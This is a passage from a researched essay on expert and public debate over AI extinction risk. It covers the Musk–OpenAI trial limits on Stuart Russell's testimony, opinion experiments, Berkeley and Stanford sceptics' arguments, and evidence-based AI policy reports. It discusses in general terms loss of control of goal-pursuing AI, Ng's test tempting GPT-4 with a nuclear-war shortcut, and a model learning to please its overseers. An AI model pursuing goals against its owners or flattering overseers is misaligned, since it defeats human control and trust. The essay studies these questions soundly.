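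| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | Extinction probabilities he had not analysed himself, and the danger of prejudice |

OpenAI had attacked the third opinion as "nothing more than Russell's say-so". Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell's experience in AI and safety policy counted, so his standing helped to get that opinion admitted. She excluded the fourth despite his standing, because an expert witness may not simply pass on what others have said outside court. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, and Musk's lawyers confirmed that he didn't adopt them as his own.

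OpenAI's lawyer had told the judge that Russell himself put the risk at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. Compounded, that is 10 to 26 per cent over the decade. The lawyers disagreed about whose numbers these were, so jurors might easily have taken them for a Berkeley professor's own calculation.

The judge restricted testimony about catastrophe without ruling that catastrophe was unlikely. In March she objected largely to the numbers, and when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised the subject again on 30 April, she told him, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), she also remarked that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she barred Russell from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe"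 but allowed that a federal court might one day hold a trial about such dangers.

Russell testified in May about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis. He also said that the first company to build AGI would gain a large and growing lead, and that this winner-take-all race was itself a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that he also mentioned misalignment, but notes that none of his testimony showed that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment.

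The professor had to leave extinction out of the testimony, but the jurors heard about it from Musk, a businessman with a stake in the outcome. Explaining why he had wanted a charitable AI laboratory, Musk said that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone". He didn't need a scientific basis for the claim because he was describing his own motives.

Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to decide he had sued too late and never ruled on the merits of his complaint. The verdict therefore can't show whether Russell persuaded anybody.

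### Do warnings change people's minds?

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's 2019 argument that experts significantly influence how the public sees AI's risks. It also notes that most people worry more about concrete problems, such as losing their jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest experiments in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The three online experiments had 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, or to read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

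People who read headlines about existential risks rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such disasters than people who read nothing. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the difference in the third experiment was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

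Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Ryan Calo and other critics feared. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. This result was just short of statistical significance after correction, and it didn't recur in the third experiment. All groups thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. The experiments provide good evidence about what individuals worry about, but they don't address Calo's argument that money and political attention are limited, because participants didn't have to divide a budget or front-page space between the two kinds of harm.

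People can change their rating of the risk without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in communications and policy, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They think people avoid the subject of death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

### An evening at Harvard

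In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a much longer and more personal appeal, made at an event where they were both speakers. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

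About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Both times, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

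| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved the most, perhaps because the others had already taken the arguments into account. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

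This audience was unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of those in the matched group already agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement. By comparison, 70 per cent of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The results leave out about half of those present. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. They also didn't follow people up later, so the change may not have lasted.

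Soares isn't a professor, so if the talk changed minds, it did so without a professor making the case. But Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the event and a Harvard physicist led the discussion, so the audience may still have given the argument some academic credit.

### Why climate change is a poor guide

Researchers have studied expert authority much more thoroughly for climate change than for AI. In 2024 Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment with over 10,000 people in 27 countries. Many participants underestimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and corrected their estimates when told the figure was 97 per cent. The information also slightly increased belief and worry, but it didn't directly increase support for public action.

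Nobody could honestly send an equivalent message about AI catastrophe, because AI researchers don't agree. The closest summary of their views is AI Impacts' median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, with wide disagreement on either side. Hearing that figure might well have made the Harvard audience less worried, since they started at about 50 per cent. One professor's warning avoids this problem only because it omits what the professor's colleagues think.

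No published experiment seems to have given people the same AI warning under different names, so the effect of a Berkeley professor's name on the public is still unmeasured. Field came closest, but his participants read different texts by different authors.

The effect of a professor's name wouldn't be hard to measure. Researchers could show one group a warning under the professor's name and another group the same warning under a stranger's. The name alone would probably matter less than Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines did. If it added 0.1 points on a five-point scale where answers typically vary by about one point, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or 3,200 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times that total. A third group could read the warning followed by another professor's rebuttal, which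 would be closer to what people following the public debate hear.

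## Berkeley and Stanford faculty who rejected the warning

Several professors at Russell's own university, Berkeley, did not share his alarm, although Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) presented his *Human Compatible* as proof that "top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". They included the machine learning researchers Michael I. Jordan and Benjamin Recht, the roboticist Ken Goldberg and the psychologist Alison Gopnik. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning at Stanford did not share it either. Li and Manning are professors there, while Stanford University's *Stanford's Robot Makers* (2019) lists Ng as an adjunct professor, a post without tenure. He had left full-time academic work for industry years earlier.

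Between them, these professors argue that dangerous machines are too far off to be worth working on now, that intelligence is not a single quantity that turns into power, that present harms matter more, and that the warning does damage by discouraging young researchers and helping large companies. Only the first objection is mainly a forecast about what AI will be able to do.

### Overpopulation on Mars

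In February 2015 Ng was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an interview preserved in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might be a serious problem in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he didn't know how to do anything productive about it now. He kept using the comparison. Higginbotham heard it at a conference in San Francisco and reported it in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

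Ng's evidence came from machine translation. The best systems had trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in 40 years, Ng didn't give a direct answer.

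Ng was right that the field needed new ideas, but one of the most important came within about two years, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The systems of 2026 translate fluently, write and test software for hours at a time, and have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. No AI has "turned evil" in his sense, so his literal prediction still stands, but he had relied on a wide gap between machines and people, much of which has closed.

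Russell's reply did not depend on the date. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes it in a survey of sceptical arguments. He pointed out that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He said a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

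The other half of Ng's argument, that nobody could do useful work yet, is harder to judge. Awkwardly for him, he had helped to start some of that work himself. His 2000 paper with Russell on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour was the basis for the cooperative version that Russell's group published in 2016. However, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared such efforts to designing airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". The early Berkeley theorems describe an idealised robot that looks little like a chatbot, so Littman and Ng had a point that early safety research might not fit the machines people actually built.

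By 2023 Ng no longer described the danger as centuries away. A week after the one-sentence statement on extinction was published, he wrote in a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction. He named two signatories he respected, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and said he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind. He promised to talk to people who might explain the danger to him.

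He talked to Hinton and Bengio, but they didn't persuade him. That December he described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that humans cause them. However he worded the request, the model chose other options, such as a publicity campaign.

This is a better test of Russell's argument than the talk of evil machines, because it offers a system a harmful shortcut to a harmless goal. It showed that GPT-4's training had taught it to avoid at least one very obvious shortcut. It couldn't show what a more capable system would do with a less obvious one, or with a real weapon. Still, Ng's objection had changed from "not for centuries" to "I don't see how", and progress in AI alone isn't enough to answer that without a convincing account of how a capable system could cause human extinction.

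Goldberg's doubts were also partly about the pace of progress. In October 2015 he reviewed three books for Nature and answered the newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and their co-authors. *Countering singularity sensationalism* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces his opening, which compares fear of machines surpassing people to the "yellow peril", the racist American panic about Chinese workers in the late nineteenth century. Goldberg added that progress was "not nearly as steady as some claim". The comparison with the yellow peril suggests why people might be afraid, but it is not evidence that machines surpassing people would be harmless.

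Goldberg gave a much more technical argument in 2024, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that offers career advice to people who want to do good. He called language models a major breakthrough but said that robots have to deal with far more possibilities. English speakers typically use about 20,000 words, so there are around 10⁴³ possible strings of ten words. A hand can move in about 20 independent ways. If each had only ten settings, the hand could take 10²⁰ positions, and there would be 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of ten positions. Language models could also train on the enormous amount of text on the internet, whereas a video of somebody cracking an egg doesn't record the signals that would make a robot's fingers do the same.

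These numbers slightly exaggerate the difference, since most finger positions are useless for cracking eggs, just as most strings of words make no sense. But the shortage of data is real, and success in mathematics and programming doesn't remove it. Goldberg's argument has therefore held up better than Ng's as a forecast about robots. It doesn't answer Russell, though, because the machine Russell describes does its damage through the internet and other people's equipment and needs no hands. Goldberg may have an answer to that, but the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, told listeners that he put little weight on an intelligence explosion and that they hadn't spent their time debating it.

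### Whether intelligence is one thing

Gopnik studies how small children learn, and she thinks the idea of general intelligence is a mistake. Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission Versus Truth*, the announcement of one of her lectures, describes several kinds of intelligence that trade off against one another. Children are good at exploring, adults at using what they know to get things done, and older people at caring for others and passing on culture. On this view, there is no single scale from mouse to human to superhuman for an AI to move up.

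Goldberg says something similar in his essays about "multiplicity", his alternative to the singularity. *Multiplicity* treats AI as just one of many dimensions of intelligence and recommends combining diverse groups of people and machines. A shorter essay of the same name describes the idea as "neither science fiction nor an existential threat to humanity".

The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts most of Gopnik's premise but rejects the comforting conclusion. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and agrees that any single number for it would be arbitrary. But a system could still have a great deal of general intelligence while making mistakes that few people would make.

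Russell replied to Kevin Kelly that being better than humans at some memory tasks hasn't given chimpanzees control over their future. The same reply applies here. Suppose a machine is better than people at finding flaws in software, persuading strangers and planning ahead, but learns more slowly than any toddler in a playground. Even if nobody could say which was smarter overall, the machine would be better at most of the skills that decide who controls computers and money.

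So even if Gopnik's claim is entirely right, it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. But it weakens arguments that move from "smarter than humans" to "able to do anything", as some versions of the intelligence explosion argument do. Neither her claim nor the reply depends on how fast AI improves.

Gopnik's second argument appears in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a Science article that compares language models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one useful but incomplete figure. A language model does something similar with text, so a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. On this account, a language model has no plans of its own, just as a library has none, and more data and computing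 power will improve it without ever making it an agent.

They allow that there is "no reason, in principle" why a future machine couldn't explore the world and revise its beliefs, as people and animals do. They add that people can debate how much to worry about such machines now. But they disagree with anyone who treats language models as an early version of such machines.

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged Gopnik on this in October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. He objected that the article had ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and could already prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that these models were copying patterns of reasoning from text, like a child who has learned the formula for multiplication, and were often bad at basic arithmetic. She said she would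 be impressed if one designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen said that AI was already doing this in biology. When he brought up original problems in economics, she asked whether AI could produce a new insight about the subject.

The remark about arithmetic is out of date, and the proof of a famous open conjecture can hardly be called a copy of anybody's steps. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines the same way, and that language models already exceed what we demand of individual humans.

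At an evening in Los Angeles, described by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik also said she would revise her view if a system could explore "the actual external world" by itself and change what it thought as a result. A proof can't meet that test. Software agents already do a limited version of this inside computers, where they run a program, read the error message and try something else. But she seems to have meant the physical world, where two-year-olds are still hard to match.

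It isn't clear that so much should depend on the test, though. A company can connect a language model to a computer, give it a goal and feed the result of each action back to it. The whole system then pursues the goal, even if the model is only a very good library. Farrell and colleagues also describe how central banks watched a few key variables while the housing market became unstable, which led to the financial crisis of 2008, and how market prices can leave out the cost of carbon emissions. No superintelligent agent caused either problem. People had built a powerful system around a measure that left out something they cared about, which is very close to Russell's worry.

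Gopnik told Cowen that a kitten is an intelligent agent and probably won't change the world much, while print changed it radically. She offered this as a reason to stop asking whether AI is an agent. The comparison also means someone could agree with her about what AI is and still expect it to do enormous damage.

### Harm that has already begun

Jordan, the most eminent of the Berkeley sceptics, published an essay on Medium in 2018 called "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". It opens with an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy, when a geneticist saw white spots around the baby's heart and put the risk of Down's syndrome at one in 20. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done years earlier with a lower-resolution machine, and suspected that the newer machine was picking up noise. The couple turned down a test that can cause miscarriage,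 and the baby was healthy. But other parents were getting the same result from similar machines, and he thought some were losing healthy babies because of the test.

The harm in this story comes from an ordinary system, not an intelligent machine. The system uses data from one place in another without checking whether the data still hold. Jordan thought this kind of problem needed a new branch of engineering, and that talk about AI was drawing attention away from it.

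Jordan divided the field into three parts, which Synced's *Michael I. Jordan Interview* (2018) summarizes: "human-imitative AI"; "intelligence augmentation" (tools that help people think, such as search engines); and "intelligent infrastructure" (the networks of data and devices behind services such as medicine and transport). He wrote that success at the first would not automatically solve the problems of the other two, and that human-imitative AI was still very far off. That forecast now looks poor, at least for work done with language and symbols, but his ultrasound story would be just as troubling if machines had reached human level soon afterward.

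Jordan's essay barely discusses extinction, so it is weak evidence that he had considered Russell's argument and found a flaw in it. Several of the Stanford statements are similarly weak evidence that the faculty who made them had found a flaw. Li, for example, told the Guardian in November 2023 that she respected the concern about existential risk but was more worried about "the risks that are here and now".

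Many people encountered Manning's view through Ng's letter. Ng reported him as saying that a large, quiet majority in AI builds useful software, does not share the views of "the loud AI Safety crowd", and believes that people can mitigate the risks. This summary makes Manning sound more one-sided than he was. In his original social media post, he also criticised a second loud group, the AI ethicists, for seeing dangers everywhere.

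AI Impacts' 2023 survey partly supports Manning. Most of the researchers who answered were optimistic, but more than half still saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome, and many of the optimists were less calm about the risk than he suggests.

Recht, who works on optimisation and machine learning, has been harsher. In a 2025 blog post called "The Banal Evil of AI Safety", he accused people in the industry of hypocrisy for worrying about doomsday while their chatbots harm vulnerable users. The accusation is serious, but a company that neglects a suicidal teenager could still be right about a future danger.

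In his letter, Ng lists bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentration of power among AI's present harms. He complained that regulators have less time for privacy and competition when they work on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing. The presidents of the United States and China did take up the subject the following year, agreeing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

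Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody has to choose between current and future systems, because many technical problems are common to both. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from flattering a distressed user might also help with a more powerful system that has learned to please its overseers. They are not neutral reviewers, as they sort the sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Their reply is sound for research on shared problems, but it doesn't help regulators much, because their time is limited.

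The argument from present harms depends on forecasts more than it appears to. The harms are real whatever happens to AI, but people usually put them first because catastrophe seems remote, and that reason gets weaker as capable systems arrive. Someone who thinks catastrophe will never come can still put present harms first, but someone who thought in 2018 that it was fifty years away, and now thinks it is five, has reason to reconsider their priorities.

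### Discouraged students and protected companies

In May 2026, on the Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, the podcast's host asked Jordan about the warnings from Hinton and from his Berkeley colleague Russell. Jordan called the warnings science fiction. He was most bothered by their effect on people in their twenties who want to build things that help their families. He said the field's leaders tell them either that AI will probably wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do, which he found "so demoralizing".

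He blamed the enthusiasts as much as the alarmists, and he may well be right about the mood, but he offered no evidence beyond his own impression. Marius Hobbhahn's conversations with junior academics suggest a different kind of discouragement, in which students who wanted to work on AI safety feared it would damage their careers. Both could be happening at once.

A warning's effect on morale has no bearing on whether it is true. Jordan said of fused superhuman machines, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." That can't be right as it stands, because a medical student who is demoralised to learn that a popular treatment kills patients still needs to know. Russell often says that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. On that view, the warning gives young researchers a job to do, and a student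 who finds out how to keep a powerful machine under control also helps their family.

Jordan gave some reasons for thinking the danger isn't real. He regards recursive self-improvement as a metaphor and can't see it getting out of hand like a virus. He said people will keep working alongside these systems, as pilots do with autopilots, which he credits with making crashes much rarer. He was also "kind of shocked" that some people thought superintelligence had always been the goal, since it had never been his.

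But several companies openly say that it is theirs, and they don't need his agreement. Aviation is also a strange example for him to choose. Jordan sees its safety record as proof that people and automation work well together, but Russell, who wants governments to certify AI models as they certify passenger aircraft, could credit the same record to strict rules. Both explanations are probably true, but only Jordan's supports leaving developers alone.

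At a Paris conference in February 2025, according to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, Jordan dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would gather all human knowledge into one super-AI and save humanity. He said the dream of superintelligence would first make a lot of money for the companies marketing it. On this view, a professor who warns about superintelligence is helping those companies advertise their product.

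Ng made a more political objection. In his 2023 letter, he linked approvingly to an Atlantic article that called AI doomerism "a decoy". That October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their competitors, especially developers who give their models away. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

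Hinton's reply counters the claim that companies invented the fear, but not the claim that they use it. Russell, by contrast, said in February 2026 that he believed every head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can't check what executives privately want, but if Russell is right, executives are asking for rules because only a rule that binds everyone would let them slow down.

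Ng's point about competition holds even if the danger is real and everyone asking for regulation is sincere. If a rule required developers to prove a model safe, and doing so cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would have nothing left. The rule would therefore protect the large company. This makes the objection a sound criticism of particular policies, and it doesn't depend on forecasts. But it gives no reason to think the risk is small, and lawmakers could answer it by exempting small developers or paying for their tests.

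### What the sceptics had to gain

Anyone who questions Russell's impartiality because of grants from donors worried about AI catastrophe also has reason to question that of his critics, given their shares, salaries and advisory posts.

| Professor | Company or funder | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Baidu, AI Fund, Amazon | Chief scientist of Baidu until 2017; founded AI Fund, which builds AI start-ups; joined Amazon's board in 2024 |
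| Li | World Labs | Co-founded the company, which had raised $230 million by September 2024 |
| Manning | AIX Ventures | Partner in the firm, which invests in AI start-ups |
| Goldberg | Ambi Robotics, Jacobi Robotics | Co-founder and chief scientist of both |
| Jordan | UnitedMasters, Amazon | Scientific adviser to the music company; has worked with Amazon as one of its visiting scholars |
| Gopnik | John Templeton Foundation | The foundation supported her Los Angeles talk and the podcast episode with Cowen |

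Ng's financial interest is the largest and oldest. He was already working for Baidu when he made the Mars comparison, and he has worked for or founded AI companies ever since. Russell gave his warning before anyone paid him for safety research, but it is not clear that Ng formed his view before he had a financial interest in it. There is no sign that Ng said anything he didn't believe, though concluding that AI development should slow down would have cost him money.

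As a founder of robotics companies, Goldberg has reason to promise investors a robot butler, but he spent much of his 2024 interview explaining why one wasn't coming soon. He did say he feared that exaggerated hopes would end in a crash and cost the field its funding, so his caution may also serve his long-term interests. Gopnik's link is to a charity with no AI product to sell, and UnitedMasters helps musicians keep the rights to their work. Jordan's praise for Amazon in the same podcast as "mostly to the good" deserves a little more suspicion.

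Company money doesn't predict which side a professor takes. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley co-founded the robotics company Covariant and later joined Amazon, but he also co-wrote the 2024 Science paper that warned of human extinction. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had far more at stake than any professor, all signed the extinction statement. Selection probably matters more, as it did with the donors. Companies tend to attract academics who are already hopeful about AI, just as Open Philanthropy looked for a senior academic who was already worried.

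Open Philanthropy's grants paid for students and staff at Russell's centre, whereas a founder's shares belong to the founder and could make them very rich. This difference counts against the sceptics. Russell has a personal interest too, since he has a book to sell and charged Musk's lawyers for his work as an expert witness. These interests don't show that anyone's argument is wrong, but they are a reason to give less weight to statements that readers must take largely on trust, such as Li's brief ranking of the risks or Ng's remark about Mars.

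### What happened to the claim that experts agree

Journalists often treated Russell's textbook as a reason to take him seriously. Readers who believe Russell because of his eminence need another reason to disbelieve Jordan, who rejected the warning and whom Science once described as the most influential computer scientist alive, according to Machine Learning Street Talk.

Ng took his doctorate under Jordan at Berkeley, so his agreement with Jordan isn't fully independent. Some of Russell's support likewise came from his own students and co-authors. But the sceptics can't be dismissed as a separate school, because Bengio also trained with Jordan, as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and went on to sign the warnings and testify beside Russell.

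Because the sceptics were prominent researchers themselves, nobody could honestly say that leading AI researchers agree about the danger, or even that those at Berkeley do. Their standing did less to weaken the more modest claim that the danger deserves serious discussion. Jordan rejects that claim too, as Ng did in 2015, but most of the others don't. Li says she respects the concern, and Gopnik and her co-authors think it reasonable to debate future agents. By 2023, even Ng thought he had a duty to find out what Hinton and Bengio were worried about.

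## Faculty who asked for evidence before policy

Some Berkeley and Stanford professors accepted that AI might become very dangerous but did not endorse Russell's warning. They wanted governments to know more before passing strict laws. People who hold this view now describe the danger as more serious than they did ten years ago, and they ask governments to do more.

### Three reports from Stanford's hundred-year study

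The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), the Stanford project that grew out of Horvitz's AAAI panel, asks a group of experts to assess the field about every five years. In the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Their reason, also quoted in a blog post with the same title (2016), was that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own and nobody seemed likely to in the near future.

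According to a news article that gotcha! reposted, Russell agreed that the threat wasn't imminent but questioned whether the panel's outlook was too optimistic. Tegmark thought the panel had been too quick to dismiss the risk of unforeseen technological shifts. Russell had been talking about a danger decades away, so the panel's best-known sentence didn't contradict him.

It wasn't really a judgment by Stanford's faculty either, since none of the 17 authors was a Stanford professor at the time. Only AnnaLee Saxenian came from Berkeley. The group included Brooks and Etzioni, who both publicly doubted the danger, as well as Erik Brynjolfsson, who later moved to Stanford and signed the extinction statement, and Ryan Calo, who wrote a rebuttal of that statement. Brynjolfsson and Calo could endorse the same sentence in 2016 because it was only about the near future.

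Michael Littman, who had written in 2015 that a machine takeover would probably never happen, chaired the second panel. Its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022; first released in September 2021), answered 14 questions about the field. In the answer on dangers, *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (AI100, 2021), the panel wrote that the implications of losing meaningful control over AI systems were becoming "more concerning" as the systems grew more capable and spread through infrastructure. The panel also mentioned new research on making AI less dependent on "explicit, and easily misspecified, objectives", an approach Russell had been proposing.

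Littman's panel still gave most of its attention to other dangers. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence AI100 2021 report released* (2021) lists the main ones as excessive faith in technical solutions, statistical approaches to justice, disinformation, and discrimination and risk in medicine.

The third report came out in November 2026. Smith (2026) lists its 12 main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", but it doesn't name the risks, and none of the 12 mentions extinction. Another describes cybersecurity as an area where people might misuse powerful AI systems and where the systems might themselves cause harm.

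Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired this panel, whose 12 members included Peter Norvig (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). The membership changed from one report to the next, so the stronger language may partly reflect who was writing. But the technology had also surprised people in the field. Wooldridge gave a talk at Stanford that month on why they had underestimated how far AI would get by training the same kind of model with more data and computing power (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, *AI100*, 2026).

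### The evidence paper of 2024

Stanford and Berkeley faculty had a much larger part in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a short paper dated 24 September 2024, a few days before California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) took a position between people who wanted strong regulation to prevent extreme risks and people who wanted none because they feared it would slow innovation.

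Five of the 17 authors were Stanford faculty: Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Dan Jurafsky, Sanmi Koyejo and the law professor Daniel Ho. Dawn Song and Ion Stoica were at Berkeley. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, was also at Stanford but wasn't a professor.

Their central claim is that if governments want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They don't define "highly committal", so which policies need that much evidence depends on where a government draws the line. A law that could halt a company's next model probably counts, but a public registry of capable models presumably doesn't, because they suggest one themselves.

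The faculty who asked for evidence before policy still treat the danger as possible. They write that current models may not have devastating consequences, but that much more powerful and risky ones are likely to emerge soon. They list "extreme risks" among the things to study, after discrimination, scams, cyberattacks and biological threats.

They want several kinds of evidence, from different people:

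- Researchers in universities, civil society, government and industry should study how much AI adds to each risk, and governments should help to pay for it.
- Developers should disclose more about their models, such as their size, training data and test results, and about incidents such as theft. How much to disclose, and whether to the public, trusted outsiders or only the government, needs more study.
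- Before release, testers should look for dangerous abilities, for example by trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack.
- After release, somebody should collect reports of actual misuse and harm. Bommasani and his co-authors leave open who should receive the warnings.

Bommasani and his colleagues also want evidence about the rules themselves. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order both singled out models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but they found no solid evidence for the thresholds chosen. The criticism is fair even if one shares Russell's fears, because a badly chosen threshold could miss the most dangerous model.

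### Marginal risk

They argue that studies of AI's dangers should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing tools such as search engines.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 attempted frauds succeed when criminals use search engines and translation software, and 50 succeed when they also use a new chatbot. The total risk with the chatbot is 50 in 1,000, but its marginal risk is 30 in 1,000. If the chatbot only repeated what a search engine could find, the number would stay at 20 and banning the chatbot would prevent no fraud. A demonstration that a model answers a dangerous question therefore doesn't show much until somebody checks how easily people could find the answer elsewhere.

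The result depends on what counts as an existing tool. If each new model helps five more frauds succeed than the last, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise the number from 20 to 70. Researchers can avoid this by always comparing new models with the same search engine, but people's ordinary tools will soon include last year's chatbots.

Marginal risk is also less useful for thinking about the danger that worries Russell most, which is losing control of a machine that pursues a goal against its owner's wishes. Search engines have never posed this danger, so there is almost no existing risk to subtract, and the marginal risk is about the same as the total. The comparison therefore doesn't help with the hard part, which is estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

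The idea can also be used to justify doing very little. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risks, which he said were still mostly "research questions and hypotheticals". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes him alongside the 17 academics as examples of the same demand for evidence. But the academics also wanted new transparency requirements to help produce that evidence, while Casado wanted it before any new regulation.

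### California's report and the 2025 paper

After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three people for advice on regulating AI: Li; Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions in June 2025. Liang, Ho, Song and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley were among the senior advisers.

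The group didn't support or oppose any particular bill. It warned that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". It acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely these harms are, but thought California needed a way of governing AI anyway, because early choices are hard to change later.

Li and her colleagues also explained what they would accept as evidence. Evidence-based policy in medicine often relies on randomised trials, but they thought the science of testing AI was too immature for a similar standard. They therefore accepted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Under this definition, a government doesn't have to wait for observed harm before acting.

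Several of their recommendations would produce new evidence. They suggested protecting whistleblowers in AI companies and giving outside researchers a legal "safe harbor" to test models. They also recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release, much as doctors report the side effects of drugs on the market. An AI company may know about a dangerous test result that no professor or legislator has seen, so a state that waits for published evidence partly lets the company decide when the state has enough to act.

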